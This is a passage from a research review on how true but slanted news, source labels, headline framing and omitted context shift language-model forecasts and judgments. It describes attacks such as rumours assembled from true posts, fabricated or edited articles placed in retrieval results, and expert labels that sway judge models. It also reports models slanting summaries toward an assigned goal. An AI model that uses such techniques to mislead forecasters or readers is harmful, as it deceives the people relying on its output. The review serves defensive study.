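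The discount sometimes differed between claims for a statement and claims against it. For gpt-6.1-sol, reported wording shrank the average increase only from 25.9 to 23.3 points, but shrank the average decrease from 24.7 to 16.5. If the model treated news the same way, one quotation for and one against would not cancel out, and the forecast would rise. This is speculative, because Jhang noticed the difference only after seeing the results and OLMo-2 showed the opposite pattern.

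A forecasting system may also fail to discount a source's opinion when its article summaries leave out who said it. If a summary shortens "the analyst said a default is likely" to "a default is likely", the forecasting model receives the analyst's opinion as a fact.

### Expert and source labels

News articles usually attach a name or job title to a quotation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that the same false claim swayed models far more often when the prompt credited it to an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. That is reasonable if the record is genuine, but an article that gives only an analyst's job title gives the model little evidence of how reliable the analyst is.

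Models may not be good at guessing how reliable a source is. Jhang cites a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested models on conflicting documents from different kinds of source. According to Jhang's summary, the models preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but this preference reversed when the less credible source's claim appeared several times.

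*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tested whether an expert label makes models more likely to reverse their answers. Models answered yes/no questions in medicine, science and law, with excerpts meant to settle the answers, and another assistant then disagreed with them. In the most controlled comparison, this assistant always gave the same two-sentence argument but was described either as anonymous or as a specialist in the field. The specialist label raised the share of reversed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three models. In four newer models, the average increase was 2.0 points, and none of the individual increases was statistically significant.

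Reversing an answer is sometimes right. If a model starts with a share *a* of its answers correct, revising them improves its accuracy only when

rate of changing wrong answers ÷ rate of changing correct answers > *a*/(1 − *a*).

To gain accuracy by revising its answers, a model that starts at 90% must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. When a specialist disagreed without giving any reason, all five models in Tang and Lin's main test lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.4 points more accurate when the same disagreement came from a specialist than when it was anonymous, so the specialist label did not always cause the loss.

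Source labels also affect models that grade or compare other systems' work. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two answers in 100 pairs. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labelled as written by an expert and the second as coming from an unknown source. Swapping the labels cut this to 44%. A "human" label had a smaller effect, and an "LLM" label helped an answer less than a "human" one did. The models' short explanations never mentioned the labels, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. A forecasting model's stated reasons may likewise not show that a title influenced it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that a false claim about another system's work swayed a judging model more when its source was more authoritative and its wording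 more decisive.

A label can change how reliable a model rates a text without changing what the model does. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated the same answer slightly more reliable when the label named their own source than when it named another. In a separate task, they corrected every wrong answer under both labels.

Judging is also a different task from forecasting. A judge can often find the better answer in the material itself, so a label adds little useful information, but a forecaster cannot look up the outcome, and an expert's opinion may be some of the best evidence available. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) notes a similar limit in its own experiments, which measure how sensitive models are to a source's description, not whether they have learned which sources are reliable. The label effects above are also changes in choices or ratings, so they don't show how much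 an expert's title, or a publisher's name on an article, would change a forecast's probability.

### Equivalent wording and emphasis

Equivalence framing presents the same information in different words. For example, "one in four comparable repairs finishes on time" gives the same information as "three in four comparable repairs finish late". Emphasis framing makes some facts more prominent than others. An article about the Eastmere bridge could carry the headline "Bridge deck finished two weeks early" or "Inspector orders eleven welds redone" and report both facts in the text below.

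The distinction matters for judging a model's response. If statements *A* and *B* are equivalent, then

P(event | *A*) = P(event | *B*),

so a forecast should not change when one replaces the other. The only exception is when the writer's choice of wording is itself informative, for instance because the writer knows more than the article says. The two bridge headlines, by contrast, contain different information. A model that sees only the headline should give a higher probability after reading about the deck than after reading about the welds. If it sees the full article both times, the two forecasts should be nearly the same.

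### How headlines change a model's ratings

In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (November 2026), Zhou and Zhang tested both kinds of framing in Chinese news headlines. For each of 30 real and 30 invented events, they wrote an objective headline and four variants: one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, one with a positive slant and one in the passive voice. They also collected 29 pairs of published headlines, each with one objective and one manipulative headline. Four Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was on five-point scales.

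Emotional headlines raised the severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points and positive ones lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52, compared with the objective version. The effect was smaller for the published pairs.

| Model | Emotional headline | Positive headline | Published manipulative headline | Reduction with article body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | +0.19 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | +0.54 | 80% |
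| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | +0.39 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | +0.32 | 64% |

The last column shows how much of the severity bias disappeared when the models also received the article's body. Some bias remained in every model, but a forecasting pipeline that gives its final model the article text should be less vulnerable than one that uses headlines alone. The headline can still affect whether the article passes the relevance filter.

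The models also rated the manipulative headline in the published pairs as more misleading, by 0.59 to 1.32 points on average, yet they still rated the event as more severe. A model that rates a headline as misleading evidently doesn't always correct for it.

These ratings measure severity rather than probability, so a model might rate a scandal as more serious without assigning a higher probability to the minister's resignation. The emotional headlines also replaced exact numbers with approximate ones, which changed the information as well as the wording. Zhou and Zhang give no confidence intervals that account for the repeated ratings of each event, and they acknowledge that a fuller analysis could change the range of effects.

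In the same study, Zhou and Zhang classified 63,926 headlines from three Chinese outlets. The share that used suspense, threat or several manipulative devices at once ranged from 6.8% to 17.2% across the outlets. By topic, it was 25.2% for health news and 7.3% for finance.

### Five measures of slant

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) introduces a benchmark for measuring slant in text written by language models. It has 160 invented scenarios in eight domains, including finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario contains a decision, such as whether a family should choose a certain insurance plan, with three facts in favor and three against. A model summarizes the six facts twice, first with neutral instructions and then with a role and a goal, such as an enrolment specialist trying to get more families to join a program. Neither set of instructions includes a request to mislead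 anyone.

The benchmark compares the two summaries on five measures. In the table, a positive change means a shift towards the goal or, for specificity, a loss of numbers. The averages cover 12 model configurations.

| Measure | What it measures | Average change with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favorable facts included, minus share of adverse facts included | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | Balance of text between favorable and adverse facts | 0.056 |
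| Ordering | How often a favorable fact comes before an adverse one | 0.106 |
| Specificity | Share of the numbers in the facts that the summary drops | 0.016 |
| Framing | Whether the wording of each fact helps the goal (1), hurts it (−1) or does neither (0) | 0.202 |

The measures use different scales, so the size of one change can't be compared directly with another. The emphasis score is

(*T*⁺ − *T*⁻) / (*T*⁺ + *T*⁻),

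where *T*⁺ is the amount of text about favorable facts and *T*⁻ the amount about adverse facts. Both are counts of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. A sentence that mentions several facts has its tokens divided equally among them.

Suppose a summary of the Eastmere reports spends 60 tokens on the early deck and then 40 on the council's money. A 20-token sentence follows, saying that crews are working weekends while they redo the welds, which counts as 10 favorable tokens and 10 adverse ones. The summary ends with 30 tokens on the late joints and 10 on the contractor's record. The favorable total is 60 + 40 + 10 = 110 tokens and the adverse total is 10 + 30 + 10 = 50, so the emphasis score is (110 − 50)/160 = 0.375. If a neutral summary spent equal space on each side, it would score 0 and the change would be 0.375.

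The selection score for the Eastmere summary is 0 because all six facts are included. A check for missing facts alone would therefore find nothing wrong, but the ordering measure detects the slant. Of the nine possible pairs of a favorable and an adverse fact, eight put the favorable fact first, and the ninth is a tie because the weekend crews and the welds share a sentence. Counting the tie as half gives 8.5/9, or 0.94. A neutral summary that alternated between good and bad news, starting with good, would score 6/9, or 0.67, so the change is 0.28.

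When given a goal, the models in the benchmark still included 98.9% of the favorable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% under neutral instructions. They mainly changed the order and the wording. All 12 configurations shifted towards framing that helped the goal. Favorable facts also tended to appear earlier in all 12, although one of these shifts was not statistically significant. The average ordering change was 0.106, or roughly one more pair in nine with its favorable fact first. Emphasis changed significantly in seven configurations.

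In the insurance example, the summary with a goal described the plan's annual out-of-pocket maximum as "just $8,900", which makes the cost seem small without changing the number. It also described the lack of ordinary out-of-network coverage as an "emergency safety net" and claimed that this restriction kept premiums low, which none of the six facts supported. A high framing score therefore doesn't guarantee that everything in the text is true.

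Neither larger model size nor reasoning before answering consistently reduced the slant. DeepSeek v4 with reasoning had the largest changes in both ordering and framing. Most models showed almost no slant in legal scenarios and more in media, workplace and finance ones. In a small trial with two models, Giannouris and colleagues added an instruction to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any. The framing change fell from 0.185 to 0.065 in one model and from 0.234 to 0.087 in the other. An interested party would have no reason to include such an instruction, but the builder of a forecasting system could add one to the step that summarizes articles.

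The scores partly match what people notice. Two annotators compared pairs of neutral and goal-driven summaries alongside the full list of facts. In the 25 pairs with the highest scores, they said the goal-driven summary gave a more favorable impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of their judgments, compared with 14% in the 25 pairs with the lowest scores. The framing scores are the least certain part because they come from a language model whose judgments matched a manual check in 79 of 100 cases.

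Applying these measures to news would be harder. In the benchmark, Giannouris and colleagues know all the facts and which side each one supports, whereas a forecasting system usually knows neither. The scores also give every fact the same weight. If the inspector's order matters more than the other five Eastmere facts together, a fair summary should spend more space on it, and an emphasis score of 0 would be a sign of slant. The benchmark measures how models write, so it doesn't show how far reading "just $8,900" or a reordered list would move a model's forecast.

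## Omitted context and suggestive arrangement

An accurate article can leave a gap that its reader fills with a false assumption. If it quotes a promise without the condition, the reader will probably assume the promise was unconditional. If it puts two events side by side, the reader may assume that one caused the other. These gaps differ from a missing report because they are in material the model has read.

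Suppose a summary of the news from Eastmere contains two true statements: an inspector visited the bridge on Tuesday, and the site manager resigned on Wednesday. A reader may infer that the inspector found a serious fault and the manager left because of it. Call the two facts *F* and the inferred connection *R*. The forecast should allow for both possibilities:

P(event | *F*) = P(event | *F*, *R*) × P(*R* | *F*) + P(event | *F*, not *R*) × P(not *R* | *F*).

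If *R* is true, the bridge has a 10% chance of opening on time, and if *R* is false, it has a 30% chance. If *R* has a 25% chance of being true, the forecast should be 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 25%. A reader who treats *R* as established forecasts 10%. The guess about the manager may be sensible, but the reader is wrong to give it a probability of 1. The same formula applies to omitted context if *R* stands for whatever the reader assumes about what was left out.

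### What can be missing from a true report

A report may give a striking figure without the base rate or comparison that a forecaster needs. Suppose the question is whether a retailer will go bankrupt within a year. An accurate article says that 90% of the retailers that went bankrupt last year had recently replaced their finance chief, and that this retailer has just replaced its own, but it omits the share of surviving retailers that did the same. If that share is 15%, the news has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.15 = 6 and raises the probability of bankruptcy from a base rate of 2% to only 11%. If the share is 90%, the probability stays at 2%.

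An article can also leave out a condition attached to a statement. Suppose a prime minister says the government will sign a treaty in March if parliament passes the budget first, and an article reports only the promise to sign in March. If the budget has a 40% chance of passing, and the treaty has a 90% chance of being signed in March with the budget and 5% without it, the forecast should be 39%. A model given only the article may answer 90%. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets were mandatory for a 2023 census. The claim left out that the government would provide them, so a model forecasting tablet sales might wrongly predict a surge.

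Old news can mislead a model when its date or a later reversal is missing. If pilots vote on 1 June to strike from the 10th, the report of the vote remains true after the union calls off the strike on the 5th. A model asked on the 7th whether the airline will cancel flights also needs the report that the strike is off. Even with both reports, it may not revise its forecast well. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave three small DeepSeek R1 models either the latest news update on a question or every update in order. The full sequence did not consistently improve how the models revised their forecasts, and two of them often did worse with it. The models also had trouble recognising when a forecast should stay the same.

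Finally, a news report may leave out the exact rules for resolving the forecasting question. Suppose a question asks whether a country will default by 30 June, and its rules count a missed payment as a default only after a 30-day grace period. A payment missed on 10 June cannot count as a default before 10 July, which is too late for the question. A report of the missed payment may be complete for an ordinary reader, but a forecaster who doesn't know about the grace period could take it as a strong reason to answer yes.

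Retrieved news can lead a model to misinterpret a question, even if the news is accurate. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes a question about MATS, an academic program. The search returned mostly snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered a question about the trucking show instead.

### What news previews leave out

In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied omissions in news previews, the headline and picture people see on social media before opening an article. They took the previews from an existing collection of news stories on ten topics, including politics, business and armed conflict, and removed previews that only described a scene.

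A language model first described the impression the preview gave on its own, then the impression the full article gave. It labelled the preview misleading if the article substantially changed the first impression of what had happened, why, who was responsible or how serious it was. It labelled the preview harmless if the article only added detail. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the previews separately and agreed on more than 84% of them. Li and colleagues chose 3,000 misleading and 3,000 harmless previews from those on which the models agreed, so the benchmark can't show how common misleading previews are. Three people checked the 1,000 previews in the test set, and the labels matched their judgments 94% of the time.

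In the test set, 323 of the 500 misleading previews (65%) were misleading mainly because they lacked background or conditions. This category includes missing comparison figures, time limits and later developments. It therefore covers most of the gaps described above, but the count doesn't show which is most common. The other previews mostly misrepresented an event's scale, hid a disagreement, or suggested a false cause or time. Two experts devised the categories, but a language model assigned the previews to them.

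One headline said that members of the Turkish military were standing guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square. The preview suggested that soldiers were keeping order, but the article was about a failed military coup. A forecaster who saw only the preview could badly misjudge the country's stability. Another headline said that David Kato, a Ugandan gay rights activist, "was murdered after winning an injunction" against a newspaper that had published names of gay people. The order of events was correct, but the word "after" suggested that he was killed because of the case. According to the article, police had arrested a suspect and blamed a personal dispute, but activists doubted that account.

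Many of the gaps were small. GPT-5 removed the misleading impression from 78% of the 500 previews by rewriting the headline with at most three extra words. When it also had to keep the original style and structure, it succeeded with 54%.

Models often failed to notice what a preview left out, even when they had the full article to compare it with. Qwen3-VL-8B identified 42% of the misleading previews, and a larger version with 235 billion parameters identified 76%. A version of the 8B model that reasons before answering identified 71%, but it also wrongly flagged 32% of the harmless previews, compared with 5% for the ordinary version. Li and colleagues trained a detector that did better, but a forecasting system may not have retrieved the article or report that contains the missing context.

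Some previews that count as misleading in this benchmark would do a forecaster little harm. One was labeled misleading because its headline mentioned only that Bernie Sanders was campaigning in Columbia, South Carolina, while the article was about both parties' criticism of Wall Street. The preview gave no false impression of the campaign stop. The study measured changes in interpretation, not in probability. Its results are most relevant to the step where a pipeline keeps or discards an article based on its headline and a few opening lines.

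### Rumours built from true posts

Hu and colleagues tested whether models would accept a rumour after reading only true posts that hinted at it. Their November 2026 study used Twitter material from six events in 2014 and 2015: the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the Sydney café siege, the protests in Ferguson, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings crash and Vladimir Putin's absence from public view. Journalists had labelled the rumours true, false or unverified. Hu and colleagues used 1,090 false or unverified rumours as targets and 4,950 true or non-rumour items as evidence.

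For each target, an automated system selected true material and arranged it as a short series of posts that made the rumour seem plausible without stating it as fact. The system checked the posts against the source material and rejected unsupported additions. A different model, acting as a news analyst, read the posts without knowing the target and reported what it thought had happened. It then saw the target and judged whether the posts supported it. Each of 14 models acted as the analyst five times per target.

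Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. The table shows some of them, including the two exceptions.

| Model | Year | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 91.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2025 | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 2025 | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2024 | 55.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 42.4% |

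Larger models were more resistant in the GPT-4.1 family, but in the Qwen2.5 family acceptance rose from 55.4% for the smallest model tested to 71.9% for the largest.

One target was the rumour that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The first victim was Frédéric Boisseau, a maintenance worker whom the gunmen shot in the lobby. Seven posts placed Merabet near the start of the attack and later reported his death. No post gave the order of the deaths, but the analyst model inferred from Merabet's early place in the story that he had died first. In the Sydney example, the posts mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model took 13 to be the number of hostages.

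The posts seem to have caused most of the acceptance, rather than the models' existing beliefs. In a separate test on 158 targets, Hu and colleagues compared the answers models gave with and without the posts. They also replaced the real names in the posts with invented ones.

| Model | No posts | Posts with real names | Same posts with invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
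| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5% | 89.0% | 87.8% |

The invented names matter for forecasting because the outcome of a future event cannot be in a model's training data. Hiding which event the posts described made almost no difference here, but acceptance was much lower, at 37% to 64%, when the system wrote new posts from material that already had invented names. The effect therefore depends heavily on the particular posts.

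Hu and colleagues then tested simpler versions of the construction system, using only the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours. Acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure, 69.7% without the step that arranged and ordered the posts, 63.5% without feedback and revision, and 26.8% when a single prompt did all the work. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on the arranging and ordering step. These comparisons also changed the prompts and the amount of computation, so they don't isolate the effect of order. The figures for the full procedure match those of DeepSeek-R1 14B in the main results, which suggests that the comparisons used only that model.

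Asking models to reason step by step raised their acceptance of the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours from 67.8% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 74.9% to 81.7% for DeepSeek-R1 7B. Acceptance was highest for series of posts of intermediate length, although the longer and shorter series also differed in content.

### Voting and review by another model

Hu and colleagues also tested whether voting or another model's review would correct these errors. Acceptance ranged from 59.6% to 75.0% across four model families when a majority of five runs decided, and from 57.7% to 69.5% when a separate judge read the posts and the five analysts' reports, including their reasoning and confidence.

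Majority voting corrects errors only if most runs are right. If each run independently had a 70% chance of accepting a rumour, a majority of five would accept it 84% of the time. The actual majority rates were closer to the individual rates, which suggests that runs given the same posts tended to produce the same answer, accepting some rumours almost every time and rejecting others.

All five analysts accepted the "first victim" rumour, and so did the judge. Four of the five accepted a rumour that the Ottawa gunman was a convert to Islam, but the judge overruled them. The judge was DeepSeek-R1 14B, which had accepted 76.8% of the rumours as an analyst, so a stronger model might have corrected more of the errors.

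### Which posts change a model's judgment

To find out which posts mattered, Hu and colleagues measured how much each one, shown alone, changed the odds that a model would call the rumour true. They then removed the most influential post from the full series and compared the effect with that of removing another post at random. They ran this test on six small open models, using 223 series of posts about 37 rumours. They had chosen series that had already misled another model.

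Removing the most influential post cut the odds of a "true" answer by a factor of about 15 on average, compared with removing a random post. A cut that large would lower a 90% probability of "true" to 37%. The factor ranged from less than 1.1 for the smallest DeepSeek model to more than 2,000 for Qwen2.5 14B. Removing the influential post changed the verdict from "true" to "false" in 15.5% of all series, compared with 4.8% for a random post. The models had initially judged only about 60% of the series "true", so removing the influential post reversed roughly a quarter of those verdicts. In most of the others, the remaining posts were enough to keep the verdict.

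Hu and colleagues also inserted the influential posts into 349 series of ordinary reports about the same events. The odds of a "true" answer rose by about 8% on average (95% confidence interval −4% to +22%), with increases in some models and decreases in others. Posts that were persuasive in their original series therefore had no reliable effect elsewhere. Likewise, news of the site manager's resignation may suggest a serious fault when it follows an inspector's visit, but not when it appears among routine staff changes.

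A forecasting system that distrusted every item with an unusually large influence would also distrust some good evidence. Hu and colleagues created artificial worlds in which they knew every fact, and had the same system write posts that really did establish a conclusion. Three models correctly accepted these conclusions 96% to 100% of the time.

For each series, the researchers measured how much the posts differed in their individual influence on the model. They set a cutoff using short, plain fragments and counted how many of the longer series exceeded it. Depending on the model, 73% to 100% of the misleading series exceeded the cutoff, as did 81% to 100% of the well-supported ones. For Qwen3 8B, the influence of individual posts usually varied more in the well-supported series than in the misleading ones. A system using this measure would therefore flag sound evidence as well. Posts can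 differ in influence for good reason. For example, an inspector's order closing the Eastmere bridge until August should change a June forecast more than any other report. Hu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that checks whether posts support a claim instead of how much they influence the model.

### From accepted rumours to forecasts

Many of the rumours in the main experiment may not have been false. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) gives the number of false and unverified rumour threads in the original Twitter data, and its totals match the experiment's 1,090 targets event by event. Of these, 402 were false and 688 (63%) were unverified. The table compares these labels with the average acceptance rates that Hu and colleagues report for the eight proprietary and six open models.

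| Event | False | Unverified | Accepted, proprietary models | Accepted, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Charlie Hebdo* | 116 | 149 | 78.0% | 69.3% |
| Sydney siege | 86 | 54 | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Ferguson | 8 | 266 | 68.3% | 64.6% |
| Ottawa shooting | 72 | 69 | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Germanwings | 111 | 33 | 64.7% | 61.4% |
| Putin missing | 9 | 117 | 51.8% | 54.5% |

A model that accepts an unverified rumour is still making a mistake if the posts don't establish it, even though the rumour might turn out to be true. The high acceptance rates don't seem to come mainly from unverified rumours. Ferguson and the Putin event had the largest shares of unverified rumours but lower acceptance rates than *Charlie Hebdo*, Sydney and Ottawa. Six events are too few to be sure, and the study does not report acceptance separately for false and unverified rumours.

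The number of different rumours is also probably much smaller than 1,090, because Kochkina and colleagues counted Twitter threads, and several threads can repeat the same rumour. For their later tests, Hu and colleagues used a set of 158 targets with the duplicates removed, and the main results appear to rest on a set of about that size. In the Putin event, for example, the acceptance rates of all five GPT models are multiples of one-thirtieth, as five runs on six rumours would produce. Weighting GPT-4.1's rates by the number of targets listed for each event gives an overall rate of 61%, not the reported 65.9%. The acceptance rates may still be sound, but they would cover fewer situations than the figure of 1,090 suggests.

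The models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had reported these same rates for all 14 models in January. The newest, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also the most resistant. That is encouraging, but one model doesn't establish a trend, and Haiku still accepted 42.4% of the rumours.

Acceptance also doesn't show how likely a model thought a rumour was, since it could have accepted one it considered only 55% likely. The attack in the "first victim" rumour killed twelve people, so someone who knew only that Merabet was one of them would give him a 1 in 12 chance of having died first. If reports placing a victim near the start of the attack are five times as likely when that person died first, his chance rises from 8% to 31%. The posts would then be evidence for the rumour, but not enough to make it more likely than not.

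Hu and colleagues asked the analysts to score their confidence in the interpretation they gave before seeing the target, not the probability that the rumour was true. Lu and Zhang measured how many percentage points further an added article moved a forecast than a neutral one did, but their added articles were fabricated.

A forecaster also usually reads more than one party's selection of posts, and other articles may correctly supply the missing context. But forecasting models sometimes rely on rumours in ordinary search results. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* lists this among their recurring failures, including cases where a rumour changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

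Even when a model fully accepts a false connection, the effect on its forecast depends on how much the connection matters to the question. In the Eastmere example, wrongly accepting that the manager resigned over a fault lowers the forecast from 25% to 10%. If the question were whether the town would hold its summer fair, the same mistake might not change the forecast.

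## How far slanted but true material moves a forecast

No published experiment seems to have given a forecasting model deliberately slanted but true articles and then scored its probabilities. Hu and colleagues came closest, but they measured whether models accepted rumours. The tests with one-sided arguments and slanted headlines measured opinions and severity ratings. Any estimate of how far slanted but true articles move a forecast therefore has to rely on experiments with ordinary news, balanced articles or fabricated articles.

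*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from a study of human persuasion, in which a model argued for conspiracy theories in conversation. When the model was told to use only accurate information and still argued for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect on belief. The paper compares this to paltering, since the model could still emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context and place true claims side by side. The unrestricted model's effect did not depend on widespread inaccuracy either, so the 64% does not measure the strength of true material relative to lies. A forecasting model reading the news may also respond differently from a person in a conversation.

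### Ordinary news about the war in Ukraine

In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) measured how ordinary news changes language models' predictions about the war in Ukraine. They used 111 questions from Polymarket, a site where traders bet on events. Sixty-five were about territory, such as whether one side would control a city by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy. On about eight dates per question, the models predicted what the market price would be between six hours and seven days later.

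The researchers varied what the models could read. The table gives the average error of the seven-day territorial predictions, compared with assuming that the price would stay the same. A positive figure means that the model did worse than this assumption.

| Material given to the model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market description and price data | −5.3% | +3.5% | +12.9% |
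| The same, plus a price chart | −4.9% | +2.3% | +5.6% |
| Market description, price data and English-language news | −1.6% | +5.9% | +16.9% |
| All of the above, plus a war map and traders' comments | +1.0% | +15.5% | +19.4% |
| All of the above, plus Ukrainian military sources | −1.8% | +12.3% | +15.5% |

Khandoga and colleagues also measured bias, the average amount by which predictions exceeded the later market price. A positive bias means the models overestimated the chance that Russia would capture territory. With only the market description and price data, the three models' average bias was +2.0 percentage points. It rose to +3.4 with all the English-language material and fell slightly to +3.2 when the researchers added Ukrainian sources.

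The English-language material therefore added 1.4 points on average. It added 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Flash result was not statistically significant. The effect was smaller for shorter-range predictions, at 0.8 points for three days ahead and 0.3 for one day.

These shifts may be small partly because every prompt included the current price, which gave the models a strong starting point. Most of the events were also unlikely, and only three of the 65 territorial questions resolved yes. The same evidence moves a low probability by fewer percentage points than one near 50%. For example, a report with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises a probability from 8% to 9.4%, or from 50% to 54.5%. Forecasts could shift much more when the forecaster cannot see a market price and the question has a less certain outcome.

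When the English-language material raised a prediction, the change was in the wrong direction 64% to 72% of the time. Khandoga and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from chance. That baseline is probably too low, because most prices on events that never happen must eventually fall towards zero, so even random upward changes would be wrong more than half the time. A fourth model, whose training data included the outcomes, was wrong at a similar rate of 72%. The researchers take this as evidence that the error came from the news rather than from gaps in the models' knowledge, but falling prices could also explain it.

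The market price is also an imperfect reference. Polymarket overestimated Russian captures by 3.5 points, so the models' bias was probably larger when measured against outcomes than against the price. Too few questions resolved yes for the researchers to compare the models using outcomes alone.

The English-language news articles alone increased the models' error by 2 to 4% of the baseline error, while the full set of English-language material increased it by 6 to 12%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of the increase appeared only when the model also had the chart, the map and the traders' comments. None of these increases was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

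The study also doesn't separate the effect of which sources were chosen from the effect of how they describe events, and the researchers did not check whether the articles were true. The 16,457 articles were all in English, and 89% came from Western media. As evidence of framing, Khandoga and colleagues point to the models' written reasoning, where "advance into" appeared 77 times near a mention of Russia and never near one of Ukraine, and "if Russia succeeds" appeared 60 times but "if Ukraine succeeds" never did. However, many of the questions were about whether Russia would capture a town, so neutral articles could have produced some of this imbalance.

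Adding Ukrainian sources reduced the bias of each model by 0.1 to 0.3 points. These sources included 16 Telegram channels, all with a Ukrainian perspective, so they may have supplied missing evidence or just had the opposite slant. The improvement over English-language material alone was not statistically significant. On the diplomatic questions, the Ukrainian sources increased the error of both Gemini models by about 6%. A wider range of sources can evidently add irrelevant material as well as correct a slant.

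### One genuine article and one fabricated article

Zhang and Stadie tested how individual articles affect forecasts on prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. For 308 questions, they placed a fabricated article at the top of the five passages a model read. As a control, they put a genuine article that the system had not retrieved in the same position for 90 questions. They counted decision flips, meaning forecasts that moved across 50% in either direction.

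| Article added | Decision flips | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 5.2% to 8.7% |
| Genuine | 17.4% | 11.8% to 23.7% |
| Fabricated | 51.6% | 47.0% to 55.8% |

The first row is a baseline from runs in which the system did not retrieve the fabricated article, so its flips were due to random variation between runs. Subtracting this baseline leaves about 10 percentage points for a genuine article and 45 for a fabricated one. By this measure, a genuine article had a little under a quarter of the effect of a fabricated one, though the three rates come from different sets of questions.

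The genuine articles were not chosen to push the forecast one way, so the control may understate the effect of deliberate slant. Some of them must have supported the model's initial forecast. If half did, and these flipped forecasts only at the floor rate of 7%, the other half must have flipped about 28% to give an average of 17%. Someone who could pick the most persuasive of many genuine articles might flip even more forecasts.

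Zhang and Stadie also report that the fabricated articles reversed 74% of the market forecasts that originally opposed them. This rate cannot be compared with the 17% for genuine articles, because it leaves out forecasts that already agreed with the fabricated article. No such rate can be calculated for a genuine article that nobody chose for its direction. About two-thirds of the forecasts originally opposed the fabricated article. Only about 5% of the remaining third changed sides, which brings the flip rate for all forecasts down to 52%.

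Another of their experiments, on stock questions, gives a rough idea of how much less persuasive an article is when it stays close to real events. They changed one fact in each of 46 genuine articles so that the article supported a chosen direction. The edited articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, compared with 74% for wholly invented articles and 17% for a second run with nothing added. Each edited article contains a falsehood, so the experiment does not directly test slanted but true material. However, a true article would presumably be as persuasive as an invented one only if something equally dramatic had really happened.

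All these effects were probably larger because the article came first and made up a fifth of what the model read. In Zhang and Stadie's reconstruction of AIA Forecaster, each agent read about 22 passages. A fabricated article at the top of the first search flipped 39% of the agents' stock decisions and 34% of the final combined forecasts, compared with 60% of decisions for a system that searched only once. However, when the researchers only added the article to the archive, the reconstruction found it in 88% of runs and the single-search system in 17%. A system that reads more may therefore give each slanted article less weight but encounter more of them.

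On stock questions, the models predicted the right direction 48% of the time without a fabricated article and 52% with one, so average accuracy showed little of the articles' effect. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. The articles were right about half the time, so the gains and losses nearly canceled out. Slanted true articles could have a similarly large effect on individual forecasts without changing the average score.

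### Five balanced articles

Lu and Zhang used a different control. For each of their 500 questions, they compared adding five articles written to give balanced coverage of the topic with adding five fabricated articles that all supported one answer. They tested a small Hermes model and two versions of a small Qwen model, one of which had a stricter relevance filter and a cautious prompt that emphasised base rates.

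The table shows the average shift in percentage points. The last two columns give the shift towards the answer the fabricated articles supported, after removing the effect of balanced articles.

| Forecaster | Balanced articles | Fabricated "yes" articles, net | Fabricated "no" articles, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | +3.6 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, cautious | +7.0 | 22.1 | 14.7 |
| Hermes | +2.9 | 12.7 | not reported |

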